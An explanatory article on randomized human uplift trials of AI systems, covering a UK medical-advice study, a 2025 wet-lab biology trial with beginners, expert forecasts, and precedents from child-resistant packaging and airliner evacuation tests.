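# Controlled human testing of AI systems: design, purpose and precedents from other safety-critical fields

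## What a controlled human test of an AI system is

A controlled human test of an AI system is a study in which researchers recruit people, give them tasks under fixed conditions, and measure how the system affects them. It tests the person and the system together. A large language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT) may answer an exam question correctly when a researcher types it in, but a controlled human test shows whether people with access to the model reach the right answer, notice when the model is wrong, or are changed in some way that matters.

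Most of these tests are randomized controlled trials, in which participants are randomly assigned to have access to the AI system or not. In AI policy they are usually called "human uplift studies". Uplift is the difference that AI access makes to how well people do a task, though researchers dispute the word because the difference can be zero or negative. Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, interviewed 16 people who had experience running such studies. The 16 studies they discussed ranged from fewer than 20 participants to nearly 5,000, with a median of 110. Biology was the most common subject, and seven of the studies examined what an attacker could do with AI help. Ibrahim, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Static AI Evaluations*, prefer the broader term "human interaction evaluation", which covers any assessment of how a person uses a model or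 of the results.

Demand for this evidence has grown because laws such as the European Union's AI Act, and AI companies' own safety policies, now rely on evaluations of new models. But Paskov and colleagues observe that most evaluation methods compare AI systems with one another and leave out the user.

### An example: two groups write a report

Suppose a city council wants to know whether an AI assistant helps its staff write reports. Investigators recruit 200 employees and give each the same folder of documents about a flood-defence plan and two hours to write a three-page briefing. Half of the employees have the assistant and half do not, and each half is called an arm of the trial.

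Researchers assign each employee to an arm at random. If employees could choose, those who already like the assistant and are probably good at using it would pick it, and nobody could tell afterwards whether the assistant or the people had made the reports better. With random assignment, the two arms are still not identical, but skill, age and diligence differ between them only by luck, and statisticians can calculate how large a difference luck is likely to produce.

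The control condition is what the comparison group gets in place of the assistant. If the average mark is 68 out of 100 with the assistant and 61 with an ordinary search engine, the uplift over search is seven points. Compared with help from an experienced colleague, there might be no uplift. Choosing a control condition has become harder as more everyday software includes AI. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, had to direct their comparison group to Google's "Web" tab to keep AI-written overviews out of the search results.

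An outcome measure is whatever the investigators record to judge success, in this case the mark that two senior officers give each briefing against a checklist. The investigators might also record the minutes spent and the number of factual errors. If they do, they should name one measure as primary before the trial starts, because otherwise they could pick whichever gave the best result.

Blinding means keeping people from knowing who is in which arm of a trial. The officers who mark the briefings can be blinded, but the writers cannot, because no placebo exists for a language model, as Zhang and colleagues note of their own participants. Some of the seven points may therefore come from the writers' expectations of AI rather than from the assistant. Investigators can still withhold the study's purpose and design. In *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (2026), a randomized study of trust in AI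 health information, participants were told only that the study concerned general attitudes. They did not know its aim, its hypotheses or its five conditions.

How far the council should trust the seven points depends on three kinds of validity. Construct validity is whether the marks measure what the council cares about. AI-assisted prose tends to be smooth and long, and a marker may reward that in a briefing that misses the main objection to the flood plan. Internal validity is whether the assistant caused the difference in marks. It suffers if people in the control arm use a chatbot on their phones (contamination), if the weaker writers in one arm drop out, or if the company behind the assistant updates it halfway through. External validity is whether the result holds for other staff, for a report that takes three weeks, or for next year's model. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized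 Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adds a fourth kind, which is whether the statistical evidence is strong enough to support the claim. Its advice to treat any single study as evidence about one configuration of people, task and system seems right.

### Benchmarks, red teaming, A/B tests and field trials

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions that researchers put to the model alone. People may have written the questions and may grade the answers, but they are not subjects of the evaluation. Ibrahim and colleagues use this distinction to separate static from interactive testing. Benchmarks are inexpensive, and researchers can rerun them on each new model, whereas every human test needs new participants. Kulveit, Leech and colleagues (2026), in *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans*, want to keep benchmarks for that reason, but they object that the field treats how a model performs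 on its own as the only thing worth measuring. They propose benchmarks for basic screening, stand-ins for users (including simulated ones) while a design is still changing, and real participants for systems close to deployment.

In red teaming, people do use the system, but they act as attackers and try whatever they like to make it misbehave. A red team that extracts dangerous instructions from a chatbot proves that someone can do so, but there is usually no comparison group, so the result doesn't show that an ordinary person would accomplish more with the chatbot than with a library.

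An A/B test looks more like a trial, since a company randomly assigns its live users to two versions of a product and compares what they do. This method can reveal subtle effects. *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure* (Wang and Baiocchi, 2026) draws on work from 2015 that used staggered start dates to measure how people's response to online advertisements changes with exposure. But the company does not recruit the users in an A/B test or set them a task, many of them do not know that a test is running, and the company mostly sees only what its logs record.

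The border between controlled testing and product use is not sharp. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), 802 consenting US adults used the Google Health app to prepare for a doctor's appointment. Some talked to a purpose-built agent and others to a plain chatbot running on the same model, and clinicians rated the conversations without knowing which was which. The study had the consent and blinded assessment of a controlled test, but it took place inside a company's product. Both clinicians and participants rated the agent higher, yet their ratings did not significantly correlate, so a study that collected only one set would have missed information the other provided.

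A field trial uses random assignment in ordinary work. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 103 clinical officers (mid-level practitioners with a three-year diploma) at 16 Kenyan clinics to use a patient record with built-in AI advice or the record alone. Among the 9,691 patients enrolled, treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% in the AI group and 2.0% in the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The trial measured an outcome that patients care about, and clinicians were free to ignore the advice, as they would be in any clinic.

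The investigators had less control over this trial than they would have had over a controlled test. They logged 921 departures from the protocol, including 306 consultations that involved more than one clinical officer and 45 violations caused by a configuration error that gave some of the control arm access to the AI tool. Treatment failure was also rarer than they had expected, so the trial could not rule out a modest benefit. In a controlled test, the investigators choose the cases and can make sure to include hard ones, but they then have to argue that the result carries over to the clinic.

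### What the tests are for

Investigators run controlled human tests to answer three questions. One is whether the system lets people do a task they could not do before. This is the central question about misuse, and also about education and access to expertise. Zhang and colleagues gave people with little or no biology experience eight sets of difficult problems relevant to biological weapons and defences, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with access to language models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also outperformed experts working without AI on three of the four problem sets that had an expert comparison. The study was small, with ten participants alternating between the two conditions and 47 others who typically did one task each. All the work took place on a computer, so the study did not test what the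 same people could do in a laboratory.

A controlled test can also examine whether people can use and supervise the system safely. Many plans for AI in risky settings rely on a human to make the final decision. One way that human can fail is through automation bias, the habit of accepting whatever the machine proposes. *Integrating Large Language Models Into Trauma Education for Medical Students*, a small randomized pilot, found that teams of students with a language model often deferred to it. In three of the 18 simulated emergencies, every team with the model chose a wrong answer, while the teams without it generally did better.

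People can also make the opposite mistake and reject good advice, as happened in the Kenyan trial. Experts reviewed 1,000 of the AI tool's most serious warnings and rated 918 definitely or mostly safe and appropriate. The clinicians followed 195 in full, and the experts judged 716 of their decisions about whether to follow the advice to be unjustified. A benchmark of the tool alone would have measured the quality of the advice but not whether clinicians used it.

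The remaining question is how the system affects its users, such as whether it changes their beliefs, makes them dependent on it or weakens a skill. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (2026) points out that these outcomes depend on the user, the context and the course of the conversation, and that capability benchmarks were not designed to measure them. A transcript can show that a model produced a persuasive-sounding falsehood, but finding out whether it persuaded anyone requires human participants. These effects also take time to appear, and most trials do not look for them. Of the 274 randomized trials of algorithmic assistance that Wang and Baiocchi reviewed, only 51 addressed how users' behaviour changes as they get used to the tool.

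### Why testing the model alone is not enough

The clearest example is a study of medical advice, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, in which Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) asked 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom to imagine falling ill at home. Three doctors had written ten scenarios and revised them until they all agreed on the right course of action, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who had not seen those answers, listed the medical conditions that a sensible person should consider.

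Each participant worked through up to two scenarios, chose a course of action and named the conditions that led to that choice. The investigators randomly assigned participants to one of four arms. In three arms, participants had a chat window connected to a language model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), without knowing which one. Participants in the control arm used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. The investigators collected 600 responses in each arm.

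They also gave the scenarios directly to the models. Working alone, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. These participants did no better than the control arm at choosing the right action, and they were worse at naming conditions. The odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high in the control arm.

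When given the full text of a scenario, the three models named a relevant condition between 91% and 99% of the time. In conversations with participants, they did so between 66% and 73% of the time, largely because participants left out information. Bean and colleagues read 30 conversations closely and found that 16 opened with only part of the necessary information. In seven of those, the missing symptoms came up later. The models also made mistakes. Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar words, but one was told, correctly, to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

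A second loss occurred when participants chose among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants' final lists were correct 38.7% of the time, only slightly better than if they had chosen from the models' suggestions at random.

A doctor closes the first of these gaps by taking a history. *LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late* (2026) calls it the "preformulation gap", the difference between a patient's own account and the tidy case description that a test gives a model. The paper cites a classic study of 80 new outpatients in which the referral letter and history alone led to the finally accepted diagnosis in 66. Licensing-exam questions already contain the tidy description. When Bean and colleagues tested the models on such questions about the same conditions, the scores were largely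 uncorrelated with how well people did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on the questions while its users scored below 20% on the matching scenario.

The exact figures deserve caution. The data date from August to October 2024, the models are now old, and the investigators call their results a lower bound. Participants were not ill or frightened, and they earned £2.25. The investigators published their plan for the human trial in advance but added the tests of the models alone later. The scoring did not penalize wrong guesses, which favours longer lists. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average, so their short answers may explain some of the gap between 94.9% and 34.5%.

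AI help usually does improve people's performance. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a trial with 68 students, those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, against 32.4% for those without. These students had at least some idea of what information a model needs. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* summarizes a review of 106 experiments by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people with AI outperformed people without it in 85% of studies, but that on average the combination did slightly worse than the better of the two working alone. It is therefore common for users to fall short of what the model can do alone, and less common for them to fail to beat the control arm. Zhang and colleagues found a large uplift, but the models alone still often outscored the novices using them.

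Investigators therefore can't determine the size of a model's effect on people from its score alone, and sometimes they can't even determine the direction. They have to measure the effect with people, and they take much of their method from medicine, where the randomized trial began. Aviation, nuclear power and product safety offer other examples to follow.

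## One trial from start to finish: beginners using AI in a biology laboratory

In the summer of 2025, Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran a trial that took most of the precautions medical trials take against bias. It put 153 beginners in a biology laboratory for eight weeks. Half of them had AI models and the internet, and the other half had only the internet. The trial tested whether AI would help them do the kind of work that goes into building a virus from its genetic sequence. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues published the results in February 2026 in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*.

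Language models were by then outscoring specialists on written biology tests. OpenAI's o3, for example, beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to an account that one of the trial's authors wrote for METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. But laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, which people pick up through practice and find hard to put into words, and it was unclear how far a chatbot could make up for the lack of it. The few earlier laboratory studies were small, short or both.

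### Before the first session

The investigators set five tasks. The first was a warm-up in measuring small volumes of liquid. The next three, the "core" tasks, were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. The last was measuring a quantity of RNA. The investigators used low-risk materials and kept the tasks biologically separate, so that completing all five would not produce anything dangerous. They chose success in all three core tasks as the primary outcome because a person who fails at any of them can't make a virus.

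An institutional review board (an ethics committee that has to approve research on people) and a biosafety committee approved the protocol and every later amendment. A board of experts in biosecurity, virology and national security advised on the design and authorized publication after considering its risks. Two of the trial's funders had a seat on that board, including the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body founded by AI companies. Staff at several AI companies also helped with the design. Hong and colleagues state that the funders had no authority over the design or conduct of the trial, but the companies had an interest in the result.

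The investigators registered the trial publicly before the participants began. They registered the detailed statistical plan during the trial, before anyone analysing the data knew who was in which arm. That plan changed the significance test because so few participants were succeeding that the original test would have been unreliable.

Recruits came from the Boston area and had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. About four in five were undergraduates, and half came from a biological field, so "beginner" here means new to laboratory work but not necessarily to biology. Active Site paid them by the hour, with a bonus for completing the trial.

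Everyone took safety training and then a four-hour introduction to language models, which covered writing prompts, using images and guarding against invented answers. Nobody yet knew who would have AI. If the investigators had trained only the AI arm, they could not have separated the effect of access to AI from the effect of the course.

### Assignment and daily work

An independent statistician used a computer program to assign participants at random, with separate draws for those who preferred morning sessions and those who preferred afternoons. At a time the investigators had registered in advance, the program took its starting value from a public stream of random numbers that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology maintains. This procedure prevented anyone from drawing several lists and keeping the most convenient one, and it lets others rerun the program to check the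 list. The draw put 77 people in the AI arm and 76 in the internet arm.

The two arms worked in separate rooms, in 39 sessions of four hours each. Active Site supplied laptops and phones, which participants could use only during sessions. In the internet arm, the investigators blocked every AI tool they knew of, including AI summaries in search engines, on both the devices and the network. Participants could read forums such as Reddit but not post on them, and they could not use email or messaging, to prevent them from asking a biologist for help. The AI arm had the same internet access, plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The models' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests and answers, were turned off.

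The task sheets gave only a goal. Participants had to find a method, learn what the equipment did, and choose materials from an inventory that included things they didn't need. They could try as often as they liked.

The investigators blinded the staff who assessed the samples, but the participants knew whether they had AI. Each participant had a secret code for labelling samples and a nickname, such as "Wise Wolf", for everything else. Two coordinators who knew the assignments collected samples from both rooms, mixed them and passed them on in batches, so that arrival times would not reveal which arm a sample came from. The analysts wrote the code for their analysis before they learned who was in which arm. Instruments took most of the measurements, which left little to anyone's judgement.

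### The primary outcome

Nine of the 153 participants succeeded in all three core tasks, four in the AI arm (5.2% of that arm) and five in the internet arm (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI access having any effect from cutting the success rate by about three quarters to multiplying it by about 2.6. If one more person had succeeded in the AI arm and one fewer in the internet arm, the AI arm would have had the higher rate.

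The investigators had planned the trial around much higher success rates. With so few successes, they could have detected only a very large effect, so the result does not rule out that AI helped.

Twenty-five people left early or missed too many sessions. The main analysis counts them as failures, because excluding them would have meant comparing groups no longer formed purely by random assignment. Thirteen of them were in the AI arm and 12 in the internet arm.

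Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary for general readers, lists the success rates for each task:

| Task | AI and internet | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring liquids (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |

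AI seemed to help most with growing cells. If AI access had made no difference, chance alone would still have produced a gap this large in its favour in about 6% of such trials (P = 0.059), just above the customary 5% cut-off. Participants with AI also succeeded about six days sooner on average, a difference that was statistically significant at that cut-off, and they typically needed three attempts, compared with four in the internet arm.

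Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the gap in success widened to 80% against 63% and became statistically significant. This comparison deserves less weight because people decided whether to keep coming after they knew which group they were in, and perhaps after they knew how well they were doing, so random assignment alone no longer determined who was being compared. The investigators also tested several tasks without adjusting the significance threshold for the added chance of a false positive, and they used one-sided tests, which look only for a benefit from AI. Hong and colleagues write that AI access improved performance in growing cells, and the speed result supports this claim better than the success rates do.

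### Partial progress and the pooled estimate

Few people finished the harder tasks, but many got part of the way, and a simple count of passes and failures misses that. Hong and colleagues therefore split every task except the warm-up into steps and counted how many people reached each one. The AI arm was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps. (Active Site counts 17 steps in its summary, with the AI arm ahead at 16.)

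These 21 successes are not independent, because anyone who reaches the fourth step of a task has passed the first three, so an early lead tends to persist in later steps. Some of the early steps were also minor, such as reporting that one had started or asking for materials. A statistical model that accounts for the order of the steps put the probability that AI access helped people get further at 81% to 96%, depending on the task. Some benefit is therefore likely, but most researchers would want more certainty before calling it established.

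The investigators then combined the pass-or-fail results of all five tasks. Their model assumes that the effects of AI access differ somewhat between tasks but are similar, so evidence from one task shifts the estimates for the others. It also allows for differences in ability between participants. On this analysis, AI access would multiply the chance of success at a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval (the range that holds 95% of the probability under the model) of 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability of any benefit was 85.5%.

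The 1.4-fold figure is weaker evidence than the primary outcome. Hong and colleagues fixed the primary outcome before the laboratory work began, but they devised the pooled analysis that produced the 1.4-fold figure after low success rates had left the planned analysis with too little data. They also chose the final model from four candidates, though all four gave broadly similar pooled estimates. The figure describes an average task, not the whole sequence, and most of the successes behind it came from the two easiest tasks, measuring liquids and growing cells.

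The estimate for the primary outcome depends heavily on the statistical model's assumptions. The observed ratio was 0.79, in favour of the internet arm, but the same model estimates it at 1.32, in favour of AI. The model's estimate may well be better because it uses more information, but only if AI helps to a similar degree across the tasks. The upper end of the interval is probably the most useful part for policy, because it suggests that effects larger than about 2.6-fold are unlikely for these AI models and users.

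### How participants used the AI

The investigators kept the chat transcripts and recorded which websites and programs people used. Participants in the AI arm sent an average of 23 prompts a day, did fewer web searches than the internet arm, and spent more time with the AI models than on any single website. Their use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens (the fragments of text that language models read and write) over the eight weeks. Forty percent never uploaded an image, although a picture of a failing experiment might have helped a model diagnose it.

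Heavier users of AI were not significantly more likely to succeed at growing cells. Hong and colleagues take this as evidence against a simple relationship in which more AI use brings more success. It is hard to be sure, because nobody assigned the amount of use at random. People whose experiments were failing may have asked more questions, which would hide a real benefit.

Participants in both arms named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. This fits the idea that a beginner learns some manual skills better by watching someone than by reading instructions. Between the second week and the eighth, people in the AI arm became less convinced that AI was helping them, while people in the internet arm became more convinced that it would have helped. Both arms reported similar effort and frustration, so Hong and colleagues attribute the loss of confidence to the models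 rather than to the difficulty of the work.

The exit survey also served as a check on contamination. Four people in the internet arm admitted using AI at least once, and seven gave no answer. Excluding those four did not change any of the conclusions.

The transcripts suggest that the models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells but, for assembling DNA, often produced wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. The AI arm made its first requests for materials sooner than the internet arm but was no quicker to ask for the right ones.

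A later reanalysis by SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, and RAND, a policy research institute, found that this problem was worse than the original figures implied (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). Sixty people in the AI arm had requested materials for the DNA task, and the original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly. However, many of the 56 had asked for several pieces of DNA that included the right ones. The reanalysis used the laboratory notebooks to check what people did with the pieces, and found that 27 of the 60 had used a wrong combination in their last attempt and four more had used the right pieces with the wrong method. That left 29 people who could have succeeded at the hands-on part, and 12 of them did.

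This doesn't change the result, but it does change the likely explanation. Choosing the pieces of DNA requires no manual skill, and the models frequently gave bad advice about it. That weakens some readers' conclusion that the trial confirmed that tacit knowledge keeps beginners from doing dangerous biology. The success rate of 41% among the remaining 29 may overstate beginners' manual skill, because people who chose correctly may have been more capable to begin with. Rodriguez and colleagues present it only as an upper limit.

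It also complicates the comparison others have drawn between this trial and one by Zhang and colleagues, in which beginners working at a computer were about four times as accurate with AI. *From Protocol to Pipette* (2026), a commentary on both trials, concludes that the mental barriers to dangerous biology are falling faster than the physical ones. Its author worries that a beginner could design an experiment with AI and then have trained staff or an automated laboratory carry it out. That worry is reasonable, but the two trials do not neatly separate mental barriers from physical ones, because participants in the laboratory failed partly over a problem they could have solved at a desk with better advice.

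### What experts had predicted

Before the results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median forecast was a 12% success rate on the three core tasks without AI and 27% with it. The forecasters overestimated how well the beginners would do and greatly overestimated how much the AI would help.

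The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the actual result, with medians of 30% without AI and 40% with it. The superforecasters' were closest, at 8% and 16%. The groups were small and the differences between them were not statistically significant, so the forecasts don't show that specialists underestimate how hard their work is for a newcomer.

Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to estimate the risk of a human-caused disease outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do at least $1 trillion in damage. They repeated the question three months later, after telling respondents the trial's results. Of the 65 who answered both times, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it, and the median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved closer together, but respondents had seen one another's forecasts by then, so this can't be attributed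 to the trial alone.

This is a modest change, given that the result surprised so many respondents. One explanation is that the trial bears on only one of the conditions for an outbreak, which also requires either a serious accident or someone with the intention, the materials and a way to spread the disease. Respondents did treat that one condition as relevant. When they imagined a repeat of the trial in which 25% of the AI arm succeeded, compared with 5% of the internet arm, their median estimate of the outbreak risk rose to 0.7%.

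### Compromises in the design

The investigators changed several pass marks. On the second day they added an easier standard for the warm-up, because hardly anyone was meeting the original one and participants had to pass the warm-up before starting the other tasks. They also relaxed a requirement in the DNA task before anyone had submitted a sample. After the trial had ended, they made the most consequential change, cutting the pass mark for producing the virus to a fifth of its original level on the grounds that they had given participants too little material to reach it. They did not yet know who was in which arm, so they could not have chosen a mark to favour either one. But "success" on the primary outcome in the published figures is easier to achieve than the investigators first intended.

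Separating the tasks made the trial safer and more practical, but less realistic. Participants did not have to obtain materials or set up a laboratory, some of the work was simpler than it would be in practice, and nobody carried out a whole project. Hong and colleagues therefore caution against concluding from the trial that beginners could set up a working laboratory or complete such a project without further expertise or resources.

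Some tasks still depended on others, which makes the individual results harder to interpret. Participants had to grow cells successfully before they could try to produce the virus. If AI helped with the cells, more people in the AI arm would have reached the virus task, which may explain some of the gap between 18% and 12%. Participants also chose how to divide their time, and the investigators released some tasks later than others.

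The AI models available to participants changed during the trial. OpenAI's GPT-5 became available to the AI arm on 7 August and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 on 18 August, four days before the end. The result therefore reflects a changing mix of models, and participants had little time to benefit from the newest ones. They had also received only four hours of training in using the models. Hong and colleagues say that the trial should not be used to estimate the worst case, in which a more skilled user might have better tools built around the model.

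### What the trial cost, and how long its result lasts

The trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year of concentrated work, according to the account for METR. The same account puts the cost of two leading biology benchmarks at about $0.4 million and $2.9 million, and argues that money is less of an obstacle than finding people who can run such an operation. Most of the costs are fixed, so giving participants one more model adds little to the total. But testing which of two models helps more would require a separate arm for each, with enough participants in both.

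Finding enough time is harder, because four new frontier models came out during the trial and the paper was published six months after the last session. The METR account proposes regular trials alongside the quicker tests that companies run at each release, and Active Site has committed to repeating its trial.

No laboratory trial of this kind with 2026 models appears to have been published. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still cites the 2025 trial for what beginners can do in the laboratory. In the newest evidence, Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants and cope better with badly written prompts. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. The forecasters expected less, after seeing the 2025 results. Their median prediction was that 7% of the AI arm would succeed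 in a repeat in 2026, rising to 11% by 2030. Better answers should help, but participants would still have to ask for them, recognize them and do the laboratory work by hand.

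## Stating the question, the participants and the pass mark

Before a trial can test the worry that a model helps attackers, investigators have to settle who the attackers are, what they are trying to do, which system they have, what they would use instead, and how large a difference would matter. Hong and colleagues had to narrow a worry about biological weapons in this way before they could run their laboratory trial. The size of the difference is the hardest part to settle because AI evaluation has no agreed pass mark. Two US safety tests, one for medicine bottles and one for airliners, have pass marks that regulators wrote down in advance.

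### From a worry to a claim

A testable claim about cyberattacks might be that adults who have never worked in computer security, given a chatbot and eight hours, will break into a practice network more often than similar adults who have only a search engine, by at least 20 percentage points.

Changing any part of this claim can change the answer. The attacker could be a bored student or a foreign intelligence service, and the two lack different things. "Break into" could mean completing a whole operation or getting past the first obstacle. The system includes the model, its safeguards, any tools it can operate and any training its users receive. In a trial, a model that often refuses to help is a different system from the same model with its refusals turned off.

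The claim also needs a date, because a trial measures how well people can use a model now, while someone deciding whether to release it may need to know how well people could use it after several more years of practice with AI. One researcher interviewed by Paskov and colleagues complained that people confuse these two questions. Giving participants more training brings a trial closer to the later situation but does not reproduce it.

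Another interviewee often could not tell from AI companies' published accounts what their uplift studies had involved, such as whether participants had a day or a week, or whether the task was a multiple-choice exam or a long planning exercise. Readers can't do much with the results without these details.

Before a trial starts, investigators can ask specialists and decision-makers how well the task represents the real harm, and publish what each possible result would imply. Paskov and colleagues also heard this suggestion. Doing this would make it harder to dismiss the task as irrelevant after an unwelcome result.

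### One route to a harm among many

Investigators have to choose a particular route to a harm to study. The laboratory trial covered part of one method of making a virus. Someone who wants to cause an outbreak might obtain a pathogen another way, and someone who wants to kill people might not use a pathogen. One interviewee told Paskov and colleagues that finding no uplift on one route does not rule out uplift on routes that nobody studied.

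An attacker needs only one route to work, so a single trial can provide evidence that a model is dangerous, but evidence that it is safe has to cover every serious route. Suppose there are ten routes, and a trial shows that a model gives no help with one of them. If the model has an independent 10% chance of helping with each of the other nine, there is still a 61% chance that it helps with at least one.

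Real routes are not independent, because many require the same skills. A model that gives poor advice about one laboratory procedure probably gives poor advice about similar ones, so a null result on one route somewhat lowers the odds that AI helps on others. It lowers them most when investigators chose the route where they most expected AI to help. If they chose it because it was cheap or safe to study, the result is much weaker evidence about the others.

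### The child-resistant package

*Poison Prevention Packaging*, a part of the US Code of Federal Regulations, requires American manufacturers to sell aspirin, turpentine, most prescription drugs and many other household substances in child-resistant packaging. It defines this as packaging that is significantly difficult for children under five to open within a reasonable time, and not difficult for normal adults to use properly. The definition explicitly does not require packaging that no child can open.

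The test begins with 50 children between 42 and 51 months old. Thirty percent must be 42 to 44 months old, 40% 45 to 48 months, and 30% 49 to 51 months. No more than 20% may come from one site, and no tester may handle more than 30% of the children. These rules limit the effect of one unusual site or overhelpful tester on the result.

Children take the test in pairs, in a familiar place such as their nursery school. The tester hands them identical packages and says, "Please try to open this for me." They have five minutes and may bang the package, pry at it, talk to each other and watch each other. The tester may encourage a child who loses interest but may not offer a reward or describe the test as a game.

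If either child has not succeeded after five minutes, the tester opens another package in front of them at normal speed, without explaining how. If either has not yet tried using their teeth, the tester tells them that they can. The children then have five more minutes. At least 85% of the children must fail to open the package before the demonstration, and at least 80% must fail over the full ten minutes. For packs of individually sealed pills, only the 80% mark applies, and a child counts as having opened the package after getting to more than eight pills or the amount that could seriously harm a 25-pound child, whichever is lower.

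The number of children tested depends on how clear the result is. The limits below apply to the total number of children who have opened the package.

| Children tested so far | First 5 minutes: pass | First 5 minutes: fail | Full 10 minutes: pass | Full 10 minutes: fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3 or fewer | 11 or more | 5 or fewer | 15 or more |
| 100 | 10 or fewer | 19 or more | 15 or fewer | 25 or more |
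| 150 | 18 or fewer | 26 or more | 25 or fewer | 35 or more |
| 200 | 30 or fewer | 31 or more | 40 or fewer | 41 or more |

If the count falls between the limits, the testers recruit another 50 children. A package can pass after one group only if it does much better than the official mark, with no more than three of the 50 children (6%) opening it in the first five minutes. At 200 children, the gap between pass and fail disappears, and the limit is exactly 15% for the first five minutes and 20% for the full test. Before regulators revised the test in 1995, it required 200 children, according to the Federal Register (1995), the US government's official journal. The current version needs far fewer children and costs much less when a package is clearly good or clearly bad.

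Adults must also be able to open the package. A separate panel of 100 people aged 50 to 70, half of them 60 or older, receives only the instructions printed on the package. They have five minutes to open and close it, then one minute to open and close an identical one. At least 90% must succeed, according to *Special Packaging PPPA FAQs* from the Consumer Product Safety Commission, which enforces the rules.

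The 90% figure excludes some people. Participants who can't open the package in the first five minutes try two ordinary containers, and testers drop and replace anyone who can't open both. Testers also may not include people whose illness or disability would interfere with the test, some of whom presumably take a lot of medicine. The law deals with them separately, by letting manufacturers sell one size in ordinary packaging with a warning label.

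Without the adult panel, a manufacturer could pass the test by making a bottle that nobody can open. A trial that tested only for misuse would have the same weakness, because a model that refused every request would give attackers no uplift but would be useless to everyone else. Investigators could also copy the demonstration by letting participants attempt a task, teaching them to use the AI system better, and letting them try again, with a separate pass mark for each attempt. The first attempt would show what people can do now, and the second would give some idea of what they might manage with practice.

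Other features don't transfer. The packaging test has no control group, because it measures how many children open the package and not how much difference something makes. Its participants also belong to the population that the law is meant to protect, whereas researchers testing AI systems cannot recruit terrorists. Regulators chose 85% as a defensible figure and applied it consistently; the rules do not derive it from an acceptable number of poisonings. In its consent form for adult participants, the Commission says that child-resistant packaging on prescription medicines may have saved more than 350 children's lives since 1974. That is the regulator's own estimate, but it suggests that a somewhat arbitrary pass mark can still do a lot of good.

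### Ninety seconds to leave an aircraft

The evacuation test for airliners also has a fixed pass mark, but its participants are less representative of the people it is meant to protect. *Emergency evacuation*, a section of the Code of Federal Regulations (2010), requires the manufacturer of any aircraft with more than 44 passenger seats to show that a full load of passengers and crew can reach the ground within 90 seconds in a simulated emergency. US regulators have applied the 90-second limit to manufacturers since 1967.

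*Appendix J to Part 25* of the Code of Federal Regulations sets out the detailed conditions. At least 40% of the passengers must be female, at least 35% must be over 50, and at least 15% must be both. Passengers also carry three life-size dolls in place of infants. Crew members, mechanics and training staff who work with the aircraft may not play passengers, and nobody may have taken part in a similar demonstration in the previous six months.

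The manufacturer may not rehearse the evacuation or describe it to the participants. It takes place in near-darkness, with bags and blankets scattered in the aisles. Only one exit from each pair is used, and nobody on board knows in advance which exits will work. Timing ends when the last person is on the ground, so a design that gets most people out quickly but leaves a few behind will fail.

Airbus put its double-deck A380 through this test in Hamburg in March 2006. All 853 passengers and 20 crew left through eight of the 16 exits in 78 seconds, according to *A380 successful evacuation trial* (2006), and European and US regulators then approved 853 as the aircraft's maximum number of passenger seats. *Over in a Flash* (Rosenkrans, 2007) reports that about 11 passengers left each second, and *Full-Scale Insights (Expanded Version)* (Rosenkrans, 2008) adds that they used three slides from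 the upper deck and five from the lower one.

*Jumbo Jet Evacuation Drill Injures 33* (CBS News) reported that one man broke his leg and 32 other people had minor injuries. *32 Hurt in Airbus Test Evacuation* (Los Angeles Times) counted 32 injured, including the man with the broken leg, and quoted an Airbus spokesman who called the number "in line with what to expect with a trial of this size". On either count, nearly 4% of the people on board were injured.

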